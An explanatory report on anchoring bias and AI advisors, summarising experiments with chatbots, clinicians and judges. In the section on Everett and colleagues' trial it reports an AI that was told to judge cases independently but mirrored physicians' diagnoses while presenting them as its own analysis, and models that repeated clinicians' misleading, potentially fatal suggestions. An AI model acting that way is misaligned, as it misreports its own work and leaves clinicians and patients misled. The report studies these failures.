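The closest thing to a direct comparison is an online experiment that the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies behavioural science to policy, ran in August 2025. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), BIT put a series of decisions to 3,793 adults in the UK and the US and assigned them at random to four groups:

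- One group had no AI.
- A second group could open a chat with "Pip", an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but didn't have to.
- A third group had to send Pip at least one message before answering.
- The fourth group also had to message Pip, but BIT had instructed it to ask questions that encouraged reflection and not to give answers.

In the anchoring task, people judged whether the average number of babies born per day in the US was above or below an anchor of either 100 or 50,000, then gave their own estimate. The true figure is about 9,900. The question described the anchor as a random number, which is itself a kind of warning.

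Without AI, people who had seen 50,000 gave a median estimate 23,603 higher than people who had seen 100. Optional advice reduced that gap by 14,019, and advice for everyone reduced it by 22,764. Reflective questions reduced it by 3,963, which was not statistically significant. The anchoring index is the remaining gap divided by 49,900, the difference between the two anchors.

| Group | Finished the survey | Gap between medians | Anchoring index | Approximate median after 100 | Approximate median after 50,000 |
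|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 94% | 23,603 | 0.47 | 590 | 24,200 |
| Optional advice | 83% | 9,584 | 0.19 | 590 | 10,200 |
| Advice for everyone | 70% | 839 | 0.02 | 8,800 | 9,700 |
| Reflective questions | 65% | 19,640 | 0.39 | 300 | 19,900 |

The medians in the last two columns are rough because they come from adding up the effects in BIT's statistical model. In BIT's own chart, the gap with advice for everyone is about 2,000, which gives an index of 0.04. Either way, direct advice removed nearly all of the anchoring, while reflective questions removed little or none.

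Unlike the indices, the medians show that optional advice helped people who had seen 50,000 but left the typical estimate of those who had seen 100 unchanged, at less than a tenth of the true figure. Reflective questions significantly lowered that estimate, making it even less accurate. Perhaps people who thought longer about a small number found more reasons for a small answer, but BIT did not test that.

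Reflective questions didn't save time over advice either. The median time to complete the survey was 9 minutes 48 seconds with questions, 9 minutes 49 seconds with advice, and just under 6 minutes without AI.

### How far the result can be trusted

Many people quit when they had to use the AI. Those who finished were younger on average than those who quit, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-median income. BIT therefore tested the worst-case assumption that those who quit would have given the most extreme answers, and found that some of the anchoring results could shrink substantially or even reverse.

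This problem is less of a concern when comparing advice with reflective questions than when comparing either group with no AI, because 70% and 65% are close. The two groups' gaps also differ by about 18,800 births, much more than chance would normally produce.

The bigger limitation is that the task asked for the number of US births, a published statistic that a language model can recall. People who don't know the number can't find it by reflecting on their assumptions, so the task strongly favoured advice. But no published statistic gives the value of the valuer's house, and an AI's estimate of £350,000 could be wrong.

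The questions were also not very well suited to the task. In its instructions, BIT suggested that Pip ask open questions, such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?" and what the person had learned from their own experience. BIT allowed Pip to name common decision traps but did not tell it to ask for reasons against the anchor, the method that had worked with the car experts.

A question that offered a way to work out the answer might have done much better. Suppose Pip had asked how many people live in the US and how long they live. With 330 million people and a lifespan of 80 years, a stable population needs about 4.1 million births a year, or 11,300 a day. That is close to the true figure, and the person would have worked it out themselves. The equivalent question for the valuer is what value they would estimate from the recent sales alone.

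### When a question could beat an answer

Direct advice did so well in BIT's experiment because people adopted it almost completely. Judging by the medians, people who had seen an anchor of 100 moved roughly 90% of the way to the true figure, and people who had seen 50,000 moved all the way. In ordinary advice experiments, people move an average of 39% of the way towards the advice. BIT's participants had not written down an estimate they might want to defend, and they probably assumed that a chatbot would know a national statistic.

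A correct answer from an AI removes a share of the error equal to the weight people give it. With a weight of 0.39, correct advice would lower an anchoring index of 0.47 to about 0.29. Asking the car experts for reasons lowered it to 0.16. A good question could therefore reduce anchoring more than a correct answer when people trust the AI only moderately, as experienced valuers might. This comparison relies on one small study in which the question came with a friend's opinion, so it is a better reason to test questions against answers than to prefer questions. Nobody seems to have compared consider-the-opposite with an AI's direct answer on a judgment with no answer to look up.

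Another of BIT's tasks suggests that reflective questions may help when an AI can hardly supply a correct answer. BIT asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by pushing a man in front of it. Without AI, acceptance was about 71 percentage points higher for switching than for pushing. Reflective questions reduced the difference to about 56 points, while the two groups with ordinary advice showed no significant change. BIT thinks the questions led people to notice what the cases have in common. The smaller difference isn't necessarily an improvement, because, as BIT points out, some moral theories treat pushing a man differently from pulling a lever.

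Advice again worked best on two tasks with a clearly better option. One tested the sunk cost fallacy, which is letting money already spent affect a decision about the future. When a better hotel meeting room became available, people who had paid £300 for their original room were more likely to keep it than people who had paid £30. The difference was 29 percentage points without AI and 16 when everyone got advice. In the other task, a taxi driver takes the more reliable route and hits traffic. That one bad trip made people 32 points more likely to switch to the worse route without AI, and 10 points more likely with advice. Reflective questions did not significantly change either effect.

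### When the AI sees an anchor that isn't there

BIT's remaining task shows how naming a bias can go wrong. People chose between an online magazine subscription for £43 and a print-and-online one for £92. Half also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for the same £92, which can make the combined offer look like a bargain.

Without AI, about 78% chose the online subscription when there was no decoy and 68% when there was one. When everyone received AI advice, the figures were about 85% and 55%. The advice roughly tripled the decoy's effect, from 10 percentage points to 30.

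BIT isn't certain why, but it found some clues when it tried the chatbot itself. When there was no decoy, Pip could call the situation "price anchoring", with the dearer subscription as the anchor, and this pushed people towards the cheaper one. BIT considers that a misuse of the concept, since an ordinary choice between a basic and a fuller product isn't anchoring just because one costs more. When there was a decoy, Pip could recognise it, explain that it pushes people towards the combined offer, and then recommend the combined offer as the most logical choice.

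So the AI could name a bias correctly and still give advice that reinforced it. A designer who wants an AI to flag anchoring should check what it recommends next, as well as how often it raises a false alarm. It would be safer for the AI to point out a specific fact, such as that the valuer saw the asking price before looking at the sales, than to say the valuer is biased. The valuer can check the order of events more easily than a claim about their own mind.

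### Do people learn from the questions?

One argument for reflective questions is that they may help people learn to think better on their own, so a slower method could be more useful in the long run. BIT designed its reflective version partly because of concerns that using language models weakens people's thinking. After the main tasks, it removed the AI and gave everyone two new problems. One was a choice between gym memberships that included a decoy, and the other was whether to see a badly reviewed film after buying the ticket.

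Whether people had answered reflective questions or received direct advice made no significant difference to how well they resisted the biases on either problem. However, BIT did not repeat the anchoring task, and people spent only a few minutes with the chatbot. A valuer who answers the same question about recent sales every week for a year might start asking it unprompted, but BIT's results give firms no reason to expect this after one session.

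## What have trials with clinicians found?

Trials with clinicians are a better guide than BIT's experiment to how advice affects people who already have a view. Clinicians know a lot about illness and have usually begun to form an opinion before they consult anyone, whereas the people in BIT's experiment knew almost nothing about American birth rates and so had little to weigh against the AI's answer.

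### Software that comments on a doctor's plan

Users of early medical expert systems entered facts about a patient, and the system printed a recommendation. In 1983 Perry Miller described a different kind of program, ATTENDING. An anaesthetist entered the patient's problems and a proposed anaesthetic, and ATTENDING produced comments on the plan's risks and possible alternatives. In the same year Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted a program that recommended cancer treatments so that it critiqued the doctor's own plan. Such programs became known as critiquing systems.

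A critique falls between a correction and a flag. Suppose a doctor plans to treat a breathless patient for heart failure. An AI advisor could correct the doctor by saying that the patient probably has a clot in the lung, or raise a flag by asking what else could explain the breathlessness. In a critique, it might point out that the plan includes no test for a clot, although the patient had surgery two weeks ago. This gives the doctor a specific new fact to consider and leaves the diagnosis to them. If the doctor's plan is sound, the advisor says little or nothing.

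Because a critique starts from the doctor's plan, it can mirror the doctor's anchoring. A program does this if it checks only whether the drug doses suit heart failure, and not whether the patient has heart failure.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critiquing system on medical technologists, the laboratory staff who identify antibodies in patients' blood. Across four cases, technologists who used the system made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than those who didn't (p < 0.000005). Because the comparison group had no computer help, the experiment is good evidence that a critique is better than no help, but it doesn't show whether a critique is better than simply giving the answer.

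### Training, reflection and alerts

A hospital could also try to make its doctors less prone to anchoring with courses on cognitive bias, checklists of diagnoses to rule out, or a routine pause for reflection. There is little evidence for this, at least in surgery. Aylmore, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, found only 21 studies of surgeons' biases, most of them surveys. Five identified anchoring, and one of these linked it to patients' deaths. But people who know that an operation went badly may more readily see bias in the decisions behind it. When other researchers gave 73 surgeons written cases with extra details meant to anchor them, the surgeons' decisions did not change significantly.

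Aylmore and colleagues report that debiasing reduced errors in two studies, but one of these did not test anchoring. It found that neurosurgeons who had taken an eight-week mindfulness course did better on a test of noticing things outside their focus of attention.

*Debiasing anchoring bias in the context of telemedicine* (Chua, Seth and Banerjee, 2025) tested anchoring directly, with 72 medical students. A combination of debiasing techniques reduced anchoring, mostly among students with high cognitive ability. Students were also more anchored when they had a broader range of information, which is a reason for an AI to keep its comments short.

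On-screen reminders can cause alert fatigue. Prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies, often when the warning doesn't matter for the patient they are treating, and doctors get used to clicking past it. A standard message about anchoring would be especially likely to be ignored, because it would appear in every case and contain nothing specific to that case.

### One trial, two orders of advice

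Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, cite the two 1983 programs as precedents for their system. They wrote instructions that made GPT-4 a partner for diagnosis, without retraining it, and tested it in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians, of whom 39 were residents (still training in their specialty) and 31 were fully trained. The journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), has the same main results but is more cautious, and the study is described there as exploratory.

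Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis, and listed up to three next steps. Two physicians who didn't know where the answers came from marked them out of 19.

The 27 physicians in the AI-first group entered the case and read the AI's analysis before writing their answers. The 43 in the AI-second group first wrote their answers alone, using the usual resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its reply, and kept or revised their answers.

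The system also produced a joint summary, which AI-second physicians saw straight after the AI's analysis and AI-first physicians could view if they wanted. It listed the diagnoses, said who had proposed each one, and commented on the evidence. For the breathless patient, an invented summary might look like this:

| Diagnosis | Proposed by | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening heart failure | Both | Fits the swollen legs but not the sudden onset |
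| Clot in the lung | AI | Fits the sudden onset and recent surgery; no test ordered yet |
| Pneumonia | Physician | Fits the cough, but the chest X-ray is clear |

The physician can immediately see which possibility they missed. Emergency doctors tested for that same possibility less often when a nurse's note named heart failure. The comments also cover the AI's suggestions, so the physician has some basis for rejecting them.

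| Condition | Average score | Gain over usual resources (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources | 75% | – |
| AI-second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI-first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |

The AI's own answers averaged 87%, so working with a physician did not improve on the AI alone. An earlier trial used the same cases with the ordinary version of GPT-4 and found no significant benefit to physicians. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their collaborative design, but 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, so experience could also explain part of it.

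The 75% comes from the answers the AI-second group gave before seeing the AI. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the 6.8-point gain could come from taking a second look. The AI-first gain doesn't have this weakness, since it comes from comparing randomised groups.

The 3-point gap between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient but account for only four of the 19 marks.

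Consulting the AI second still helped with those decisions. The score for them rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, and in most cases it stayed the same. The rises were also bigger, as 29 of the 52 were by at least two of the four marks, while all but one of the falls were by a single mark. In both groups, at least 96% of physicians agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses, almost certainly including some whose answers had got worse.

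### An independent opinion that wasn't

The AI was instructed to analyse each case on its own before considering the physician's answers. After reading the transcripts, Everett and colleagues suspected that it had not done so, and checked 29 cases from each group. In the AI-second group, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's first diagnoses in 48% of cases. In the AI-first group, where the AI had not seen any physician's answers, its analysis included all three diagnoses from an AI-second physician on the same case in only 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

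This is mirroring, as when AI models adopted a patient's mistaken belief, but here the AI presented the result as its own analysis. The mirroring undermines the joint summary, because "Both" in the middle column may mean only that the AI copied the physician.

The check was small, and the researchers thought of it only after seeing the data, but a larger follow-up found an effect in the same direction. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran simulations on GPT-4o with the trial's material. The AI listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 8.3% of runs without the clinician's reasoning and in 79.4% of runs with it.

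Lopez and colleagues then tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model analysed each case on its own, after reading an expert's reasoning that included the correct diagnosis, and after reading misleading reasoning that left it out. On average, the expert's reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, and the misleading reasoning lowered it by 5.4.

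Much of the gain could come from copying the expert's list, which gives the expert nothing new. The loss falls on physicians who have missed the diagnosis, the ones who need a second opinion. The loss also varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

Two remedies helped. In the three newer models tested, telling the AI that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of good reasoning. Running the same case 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that came up in more than half of the runs also removed many dangerous ones. Models then repeated 5.3% of the misleading clinician's potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32.1%.

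A simpler remedy, as with the valuer's figure, is to withhold the physician's answers until the AI has given its own. Everett and colleagues instead put the case and the physician's answers in one message and relied on an instruction telling the AI to keep them apart.

### Will physicians change a decision they have already made?

An independent second opinion is useful only if physicians are willing to act on it. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt tired and slightly short of breath after a walk. The patient had since recovered and said it was probably no big deal. Half of the physicians saw a white man in the role and half saw a Black woman, and both actors used the same script.

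The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer, they got advice from GPT-4 and could change their answer. The advice was written in advance for two of the questions and given through open chat for the other two. Accuracy rose by about 18 points in both groups, from 47% to 65% with the male patient and from 63% to 80% with the female patient, so the gap between the groups stayed about the same.

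Much of the gain came from the question about urgency. Only 12% of physicians initially chose the right answer, to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% preferred an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. Some said the patient's recovery had reassured them. The trial can't show whether the patient's own view anchored them, because every physician heard the same reassuring words.

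The trial used a single case, and no group reconsidered its answers without advice. GPT-4 also received a written description of an abnormality on the heart trace that the physicians had to spot for themselves, although Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. More worryingly, when they tried the same prompts on ChatGPT a year later, it sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed the most common mistake.

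### Two measures of good reliance

A rise in average accuracy can hide new errors because it shows only the net change. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) looked at gains and losses separately in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 physicians from 21 countries who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After recording each answer, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, an AI system. CORA searches guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages it relied on. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and then made a final choice.

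| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians fixed 110 errors and introduced 23. As in the other trials, no comparison group reconsidered without AI. But all 110 corrections were in cases where CORA was right. In another 44 cases, the physician's first answer and CORA's were both wrong, and no physician switched to the right one. Reconsideration alone therefore probably contributed little.

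Chanda and colleagues used two measures of how well physicians chose between their own answer and the AI's:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both ideally be 100%. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Automation bias, which means following a machine against one's own better evidence, results in low relative self-reliance.

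CORA was right and the physician wrong in 171 cases, and physicians switched in 110 of them, so relative AI reliance was 64.3%. The physician was right and CORA wrong in 48 cases, and physicians kept their answer in 31 and changed it in 17, so relative self-reliance was 64.6%. Physicians therefore followed about 64% of the right advice and about 35% of the wrong advice, which suggests they could tell the difference, but not very well. Those 17 changes account for most of the 23 new errors. In the other six, physicians changed a correct answer that CORA had agreed with.

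Physicians would have been more accurate on average if they had deferred to CORA more. By the study's counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while physicians using it were right in 82.6%. But always deferring would have meant giving up the right answer in all 48 cases instead of 17. Whether that policy is better depends partly on how harmful those errors are. It also depends on CORA staying that accurate, and the study used only questions for which CORA had classified the material it found as sufficient.

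### How citations made wrong answers convincing

People discount advice partly because they can't see the reasons behind it, so citations should make them more likely to accept it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, citations had this effect whether the answer was right or wrong.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | Gave up their own answer when it was right and CORA's was wrong |
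|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians almost never accepted wrong answers when the citations seemed unconvincing, but they also rejected two thirds of the right ones. When a citation seemed supportive, they accepted wrong answers nearly as often as right ones.

Physicians had some reason to trust the citations. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated it thought the citations supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should indicate whether a source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject, and warn the physician when the search found little.

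The evidence on wrong answers rests on only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't vary the citations, and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who already found the answer persuasive may have been more likely to think the citation supported it, so the table may overstate how much the citations influenced them.

### Judge separately, then compare

Together, these trials support having the AI analyse the case and the physician record an opinion without either seeing the other's opinion. The software then shows both opinions side by side, with the evidence for each, and the physician decides.

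In Everett and colleagues' trial, AI-first scored at least as well as AI-second, and better on the decisions that matter. But the AI was more accurate than its users, and AI-first can be expected to do well in that case. The AI-second physicians also often got their own diagnoses back instead of an independent opinion. The trial therefore didn't really test the arrangement it was meant to test, and a properly independent AI-second system might do better than 82%.

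Research on teamwork between clinicians and AI gives this design some support. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other. But teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than the researchers had expected.

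A physician who sees both opinions may still not use them well. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a meeting report, describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its help didn't improve their readings on average because they gave it too little weight. Its advice helped most when the AI was confident and the radiologist was not, and made readings worse when the AI was unsure. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the research, proposes showing the AI's opinion only when the clinician is uncertain. That would reduce needless interruptions, but it wouldn't help an anchored physician who is confident and wrong.

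### What written cases leave out

In a written case, somebody has already asked the questions, examined the patient and chosen which results to include. In a real clinic, anchoring can cause harm earlier, when a doctor who suspects heart failure doesn't ask about recent surgery or order the test for a clot. An AI that reads only the doctor's notes would not detect what was missing. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial assumed the information had already been gathered, and that the written format may favour an AI trained on similar texts.

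Simulated consultations are a little closer to real practice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of the 140 consultations with AI help and 65% of the 120 without it. After adjustment, the gain was 12.3 percentage points, but the interval was wide, from 2.7 to 22.6.

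Two large trials published in 2026 involved real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested what amounts to an AI-first system in two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then gave the specialist a report with a history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't used it.

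Tao and colleagues also looked for anchoring by comparing the notes of specialists who had the chatbot's report with the notes of those who didn't. The notes might differ if specialists were adopting the chatbot's conclusions. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment.

This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it is a weak test for anchoring, because a specialist who accepts a plausible but wrong diagnosis can still write a note that looks ordinary. The chatbot's suggestions also probably resembled what specialists would have thought anyway, in which case adopting them would hardly change the average. A better test would show some specialists the chatbot's diagnosis and others only the patient's symptoms, and compare how often each group was right.

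The other trial tested the critiquing system in everyday care. AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o, reads a clinician's notes as they write them and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with comments. Penda Health uses it in its Kenyan clinics, where most of the clinicians are clinical officers with a three-year diploma. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how one of these clinicians, Njeri, heard an odd whoosh in a baby's chest. Njeri credits the tool with prompting a referral to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect, and says the problem would have been missed "on any other day."

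Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied 39,849 patient visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025). Clinicians who had an AI decision-support tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers came mostly from Penda Health and OpenAI, which makes the tool's underlying model. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026).

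Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for both. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the difference may reflect better records rather than better decisions.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of them and 2.0% of patients in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes no effect. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Detecting a modest reduction in deaths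 or hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Alert fatigue may be one reason, though clinicians may also have known things about the patient that were not in the notes.

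AI Consult may also have shown green for some wrong diagnoses because the clinician's diagnosis influenced its output. The tool receives that diagnosis along with the symptoms, and misleading clinicians swayed its model, GPT-4o, more than any other in Lopez and colleagues' tests. The experts reviewed red alerts, so their figures don't measure how often this happened. Penda Health could find out by running the tool on a sample of past visits with the clinician's diagnosis removed and counting how many green signals turn red.

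## How should an AI respond to an anchored judge?

Judges usually choose a prison sentence after a prosecutor has proposed one, so they are exposed to an anchor. An AI has no correct answer to offer them, because nothing that happens after a trial can show that a sentence should have been five months instead of eight. Hospitals, by contrast, can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right.

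Suppose a judge is sentencing a woman who has stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The prosecutor asks for nine months and the judge drafts a sentence of eight. An AI finds that sentences in similar cases averaged about five months.

### Sentences that followed a roll of the dice

The supermarket case comes from the best-known experiments on anchoring in court, reported in Englich, Mussweiler and Strack's *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). German legal professionals received a realistic case file and a suggested sentence from a source that deserved no weight. They said whether the suggestion was too high or too low, then chose their own sentence.

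| Source of the suggestion | Participants | Average after low anchor | Average after high anchor | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist's question (rape case) | 42 | 25 months (anchor 12) | 33 months (anchor 36) | 0.33 |
| A demand described as random (shoplifting) | 39 | 4 months (anchor 3) | 6 months (anchor 9) | 0.33 |
| A demand set by dice (shoplifting) | 52 | 5.3 months (anchor 3) | 7.8 months (anchor 9) | 0.42 |

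*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the procedures in more detail. The participants in the second experiment were practising judges and prosecutors who averaged 13 years' experience, and the instructions said that the demand reflected no legal expertise. The participants in the third were junior lawyers with some courtroom experience, though retellings often call them judges. They rolled loaded dice and wrote the total on their own questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. Afterwards, 79% of them said the number had been irrelevant to their decision.

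In a fourth experiment, participants sorted words from the case into incriminating and exculpatory arguments. They recognised the incriminating ones faster after a high roll, which suggests that a high demand brings aggravating facts to mind. If so, an AI could help by setting out the mitigating facts, a form of the consider-the-opposite technique. But the evidence for this explanation is uneven. Englich also cites an experiment in which anchors worked even when they appeared too briefly for people to notice, but FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* lists two close, preregistered attempts to repeat that result, and both failed.

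Despite their experience, specialists in criminal law were just as anchored as other participants. They were more certain of their sentences, but certainty was unrelated to bias. An AI therefore shouldn't take a judge's confidence as a sign that the prosecutor's number had no effect.

### Anchors in more ordinary cases

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, suspect that some participants may not have taken the dice task seriously because dice are out of place in a courtroom. Their own experiments, run over many years at training conferences for judges, mostly used numbers that could plausibly come up in a case.

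In one experiment, US federal magistrate judges set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Half first ruled on a meritless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for the court to hear it. Nearly all rejected the motion, but they then awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from judges who had not seen it. In another experiment, administrative law judges set damages for a plaintiff who mentioned that someone on a court television show had won damages. The median award was $6,250 when the plaintiff didn't say how much that person had won, and $50,000 when the plaintiff said it was $415,300.

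Rachlinski and colleagues admit that most of these anchors could have carried some information. A defendant who files a motion about a $75,000 minimum may believe the claim is small. Their newer experiments are harder to explain that way. Judges asked to give a manslaughter sentence in years averaged 9.7 years, while those asked to give it in months averaged 66.4 months, or about 5.5 years. The designer of a court's software chooses that unit, probably without thinking of it as advice.

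The previous case on the list also affected sentences. New US military judges gave 1.15 years for a threat with an unloaded gun when they sentenced it first, and 1.61 years when they had just sentenced an unrelated manslaughter. They gave 8.52 years for the manslaughter when it came first and 6.65 when it came second. Among Arizona and Dutch judges, only the sentence for the lesser crime changed with the order. An AI that reads one file at a time would miss this influence, but a court's case-management system records the order of cases.

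### How strong the evidence is

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, pooled 93 effect sizes from 29 studies with 8,549 participants in total. About a quarter of the participants were legal professionals or law students. The judgments of people who saw an anchor differed from those of people who saw none by 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.44 to 0.73). The difference between people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one was 0.91 standard deviations.

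These figures are probably too high. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and a standard correction for this reduced the effects to 0.40 and 0.62. Bystranowski and colleagues warn that such corrections work poorly when the true effect varies between studies, as it does here, so the corrected figures are rough, though both are still well above zero.

Professionals were slightly less anchored than laypeople in both types of study, but neither difference was statistically significant. Irrelevant anchors also didn't have a clearly smaller effect than relevant ones.

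Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the dice experiment with lawyers. The closest is a 2015 study by Glöckner and Englich, and later researchers disagree about what it found. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, say that irrelevant anchors had no effect in it. But Bystranowski and colleagues' tables show a difference of 0.74 standard deviations between high and low irrelevant anchors, compared with 1.49 for relevant ones. Each comparison had only 44 people, so the study is better evidence that irrelevant anchors have a weaker effect than that they have none.

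The form of the question may also matter. Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that anchoring can disappear when nobody asks the participant whether the suggested number is too high or too low. The meta-analysis found no reliable difference of this kind, but the possibility is a reason to word a flag carefully. Instead of asking "Is the prosecutor's nine months too high?", which has the judge make the same comparison that anchoring experiments use, an AI could ask "Which facts make this theft more or less serious than usual?", which doesn't mention the number.

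### Why an AI can't prove a sentence wrong

In Englich's research programme, judges who read the same shoplifting file reached decisions ranging from acquittal to 15 months in prison. Decisions in the rape case ranged from acquittal to five and a half years. Experiments can show that a prosecutor's demand moved the average, but not which of those judges was mistaken.

What an AI can measure is how unusual a sentence is:

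departure = (draft sentence − average of similar cases) ÷ standard deviation of similar cases

If similar cases average five months with a standard deviation of two, the judge's eight months is 1.5 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, about 7% of sentences would be at least that long even if every judge had sentenced well. The woman may have threatened a guard, or the judge may have seen something in court that the database doesn't record.

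The average of past sentences may be biased too. Suppose judges would give three months in such cases if they heard no demand, prosecutors usually demand nine, and judges move a third of the way towards the demand. Past sentences will then average five months. An AI that brings the draft down from eight months to five makes this judge more consistent with the others, but keeps the two months that anchoring added to all their sentences.

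Past sentences also reflect other habits. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2020), in *Criminal sentencing by preferred numbers*, found that courts in England and Wales and in New South Wales favour particular numbers. If a court usually chooses six or twelve months, an AI could wrongly treat a carefully considered seven-month sentence as an anomaly. Rachlinski and colleagues also cite research that found racial disparities in US sentences, and a database of past cases would reproduce those disparities.

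### Comparable cases are anchors too

Rachlinski and colleagues tested something close to an AI's list of similar cases. They asked 242 Ohio judges to set pain-and-suffering damages for a teacher who had lost his right arm. In different versions of the case, the teacher mentioned a damages award he knew of from television and gave the amount as $150,000, as $10 million or not at all. Half of the judges also read about three real awards: $214,000 for a lost thumb, $1,050,000 for an amputated leg and back pain, and $11 million for quadriplegia with brain damage.

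| Median award | After $150,000 | No amount | After $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the three awards | $500,000 | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
| With the three awards | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Judging by the medians, the comparisons removed the effect of the high anchor but did nothing about the low one, which still cut awards by $250,000. They also raised awards by $250,000 when there was no anchor. In a second analysis, which used the square roots of the awards instead of the medians, the high anchor had no significant effect even without the comparisons, so it is doubtful that the comparisons corrected for it.

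An AI that shows a judge three cases is choosing three new anchors. It would be safer to select cases by a published rule and show the full range of sentences, along with the facts that seem to explain the differences.

Giving the judge a single competing number creates a different problem, because judges may disagree more when the two numbers are far apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus had 475 German law students sentence a man for manslaughter after reading demands from the prosecution and the defence. Each extra month in the prosecution's demand added about 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month in the defence's added about 0.37. When the demands were 105 and 75 months, students gave 89 months on average, with a standard deviation of 14. When the demands were 153 and 27 months, which have the same midpoint, the average was similar at 85 months, but the standard deviation rose to 31.

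Some students had apparently followed the prosecution and others the defence. If judges treat an AI's figure the same way, a suggestion of five months will bring some down to five and leave others near the prosecutor's nine. The average sentence would look corrected, but similar defendants could receive sentences further apart than before.

### Guidelines and the order in which judges read them

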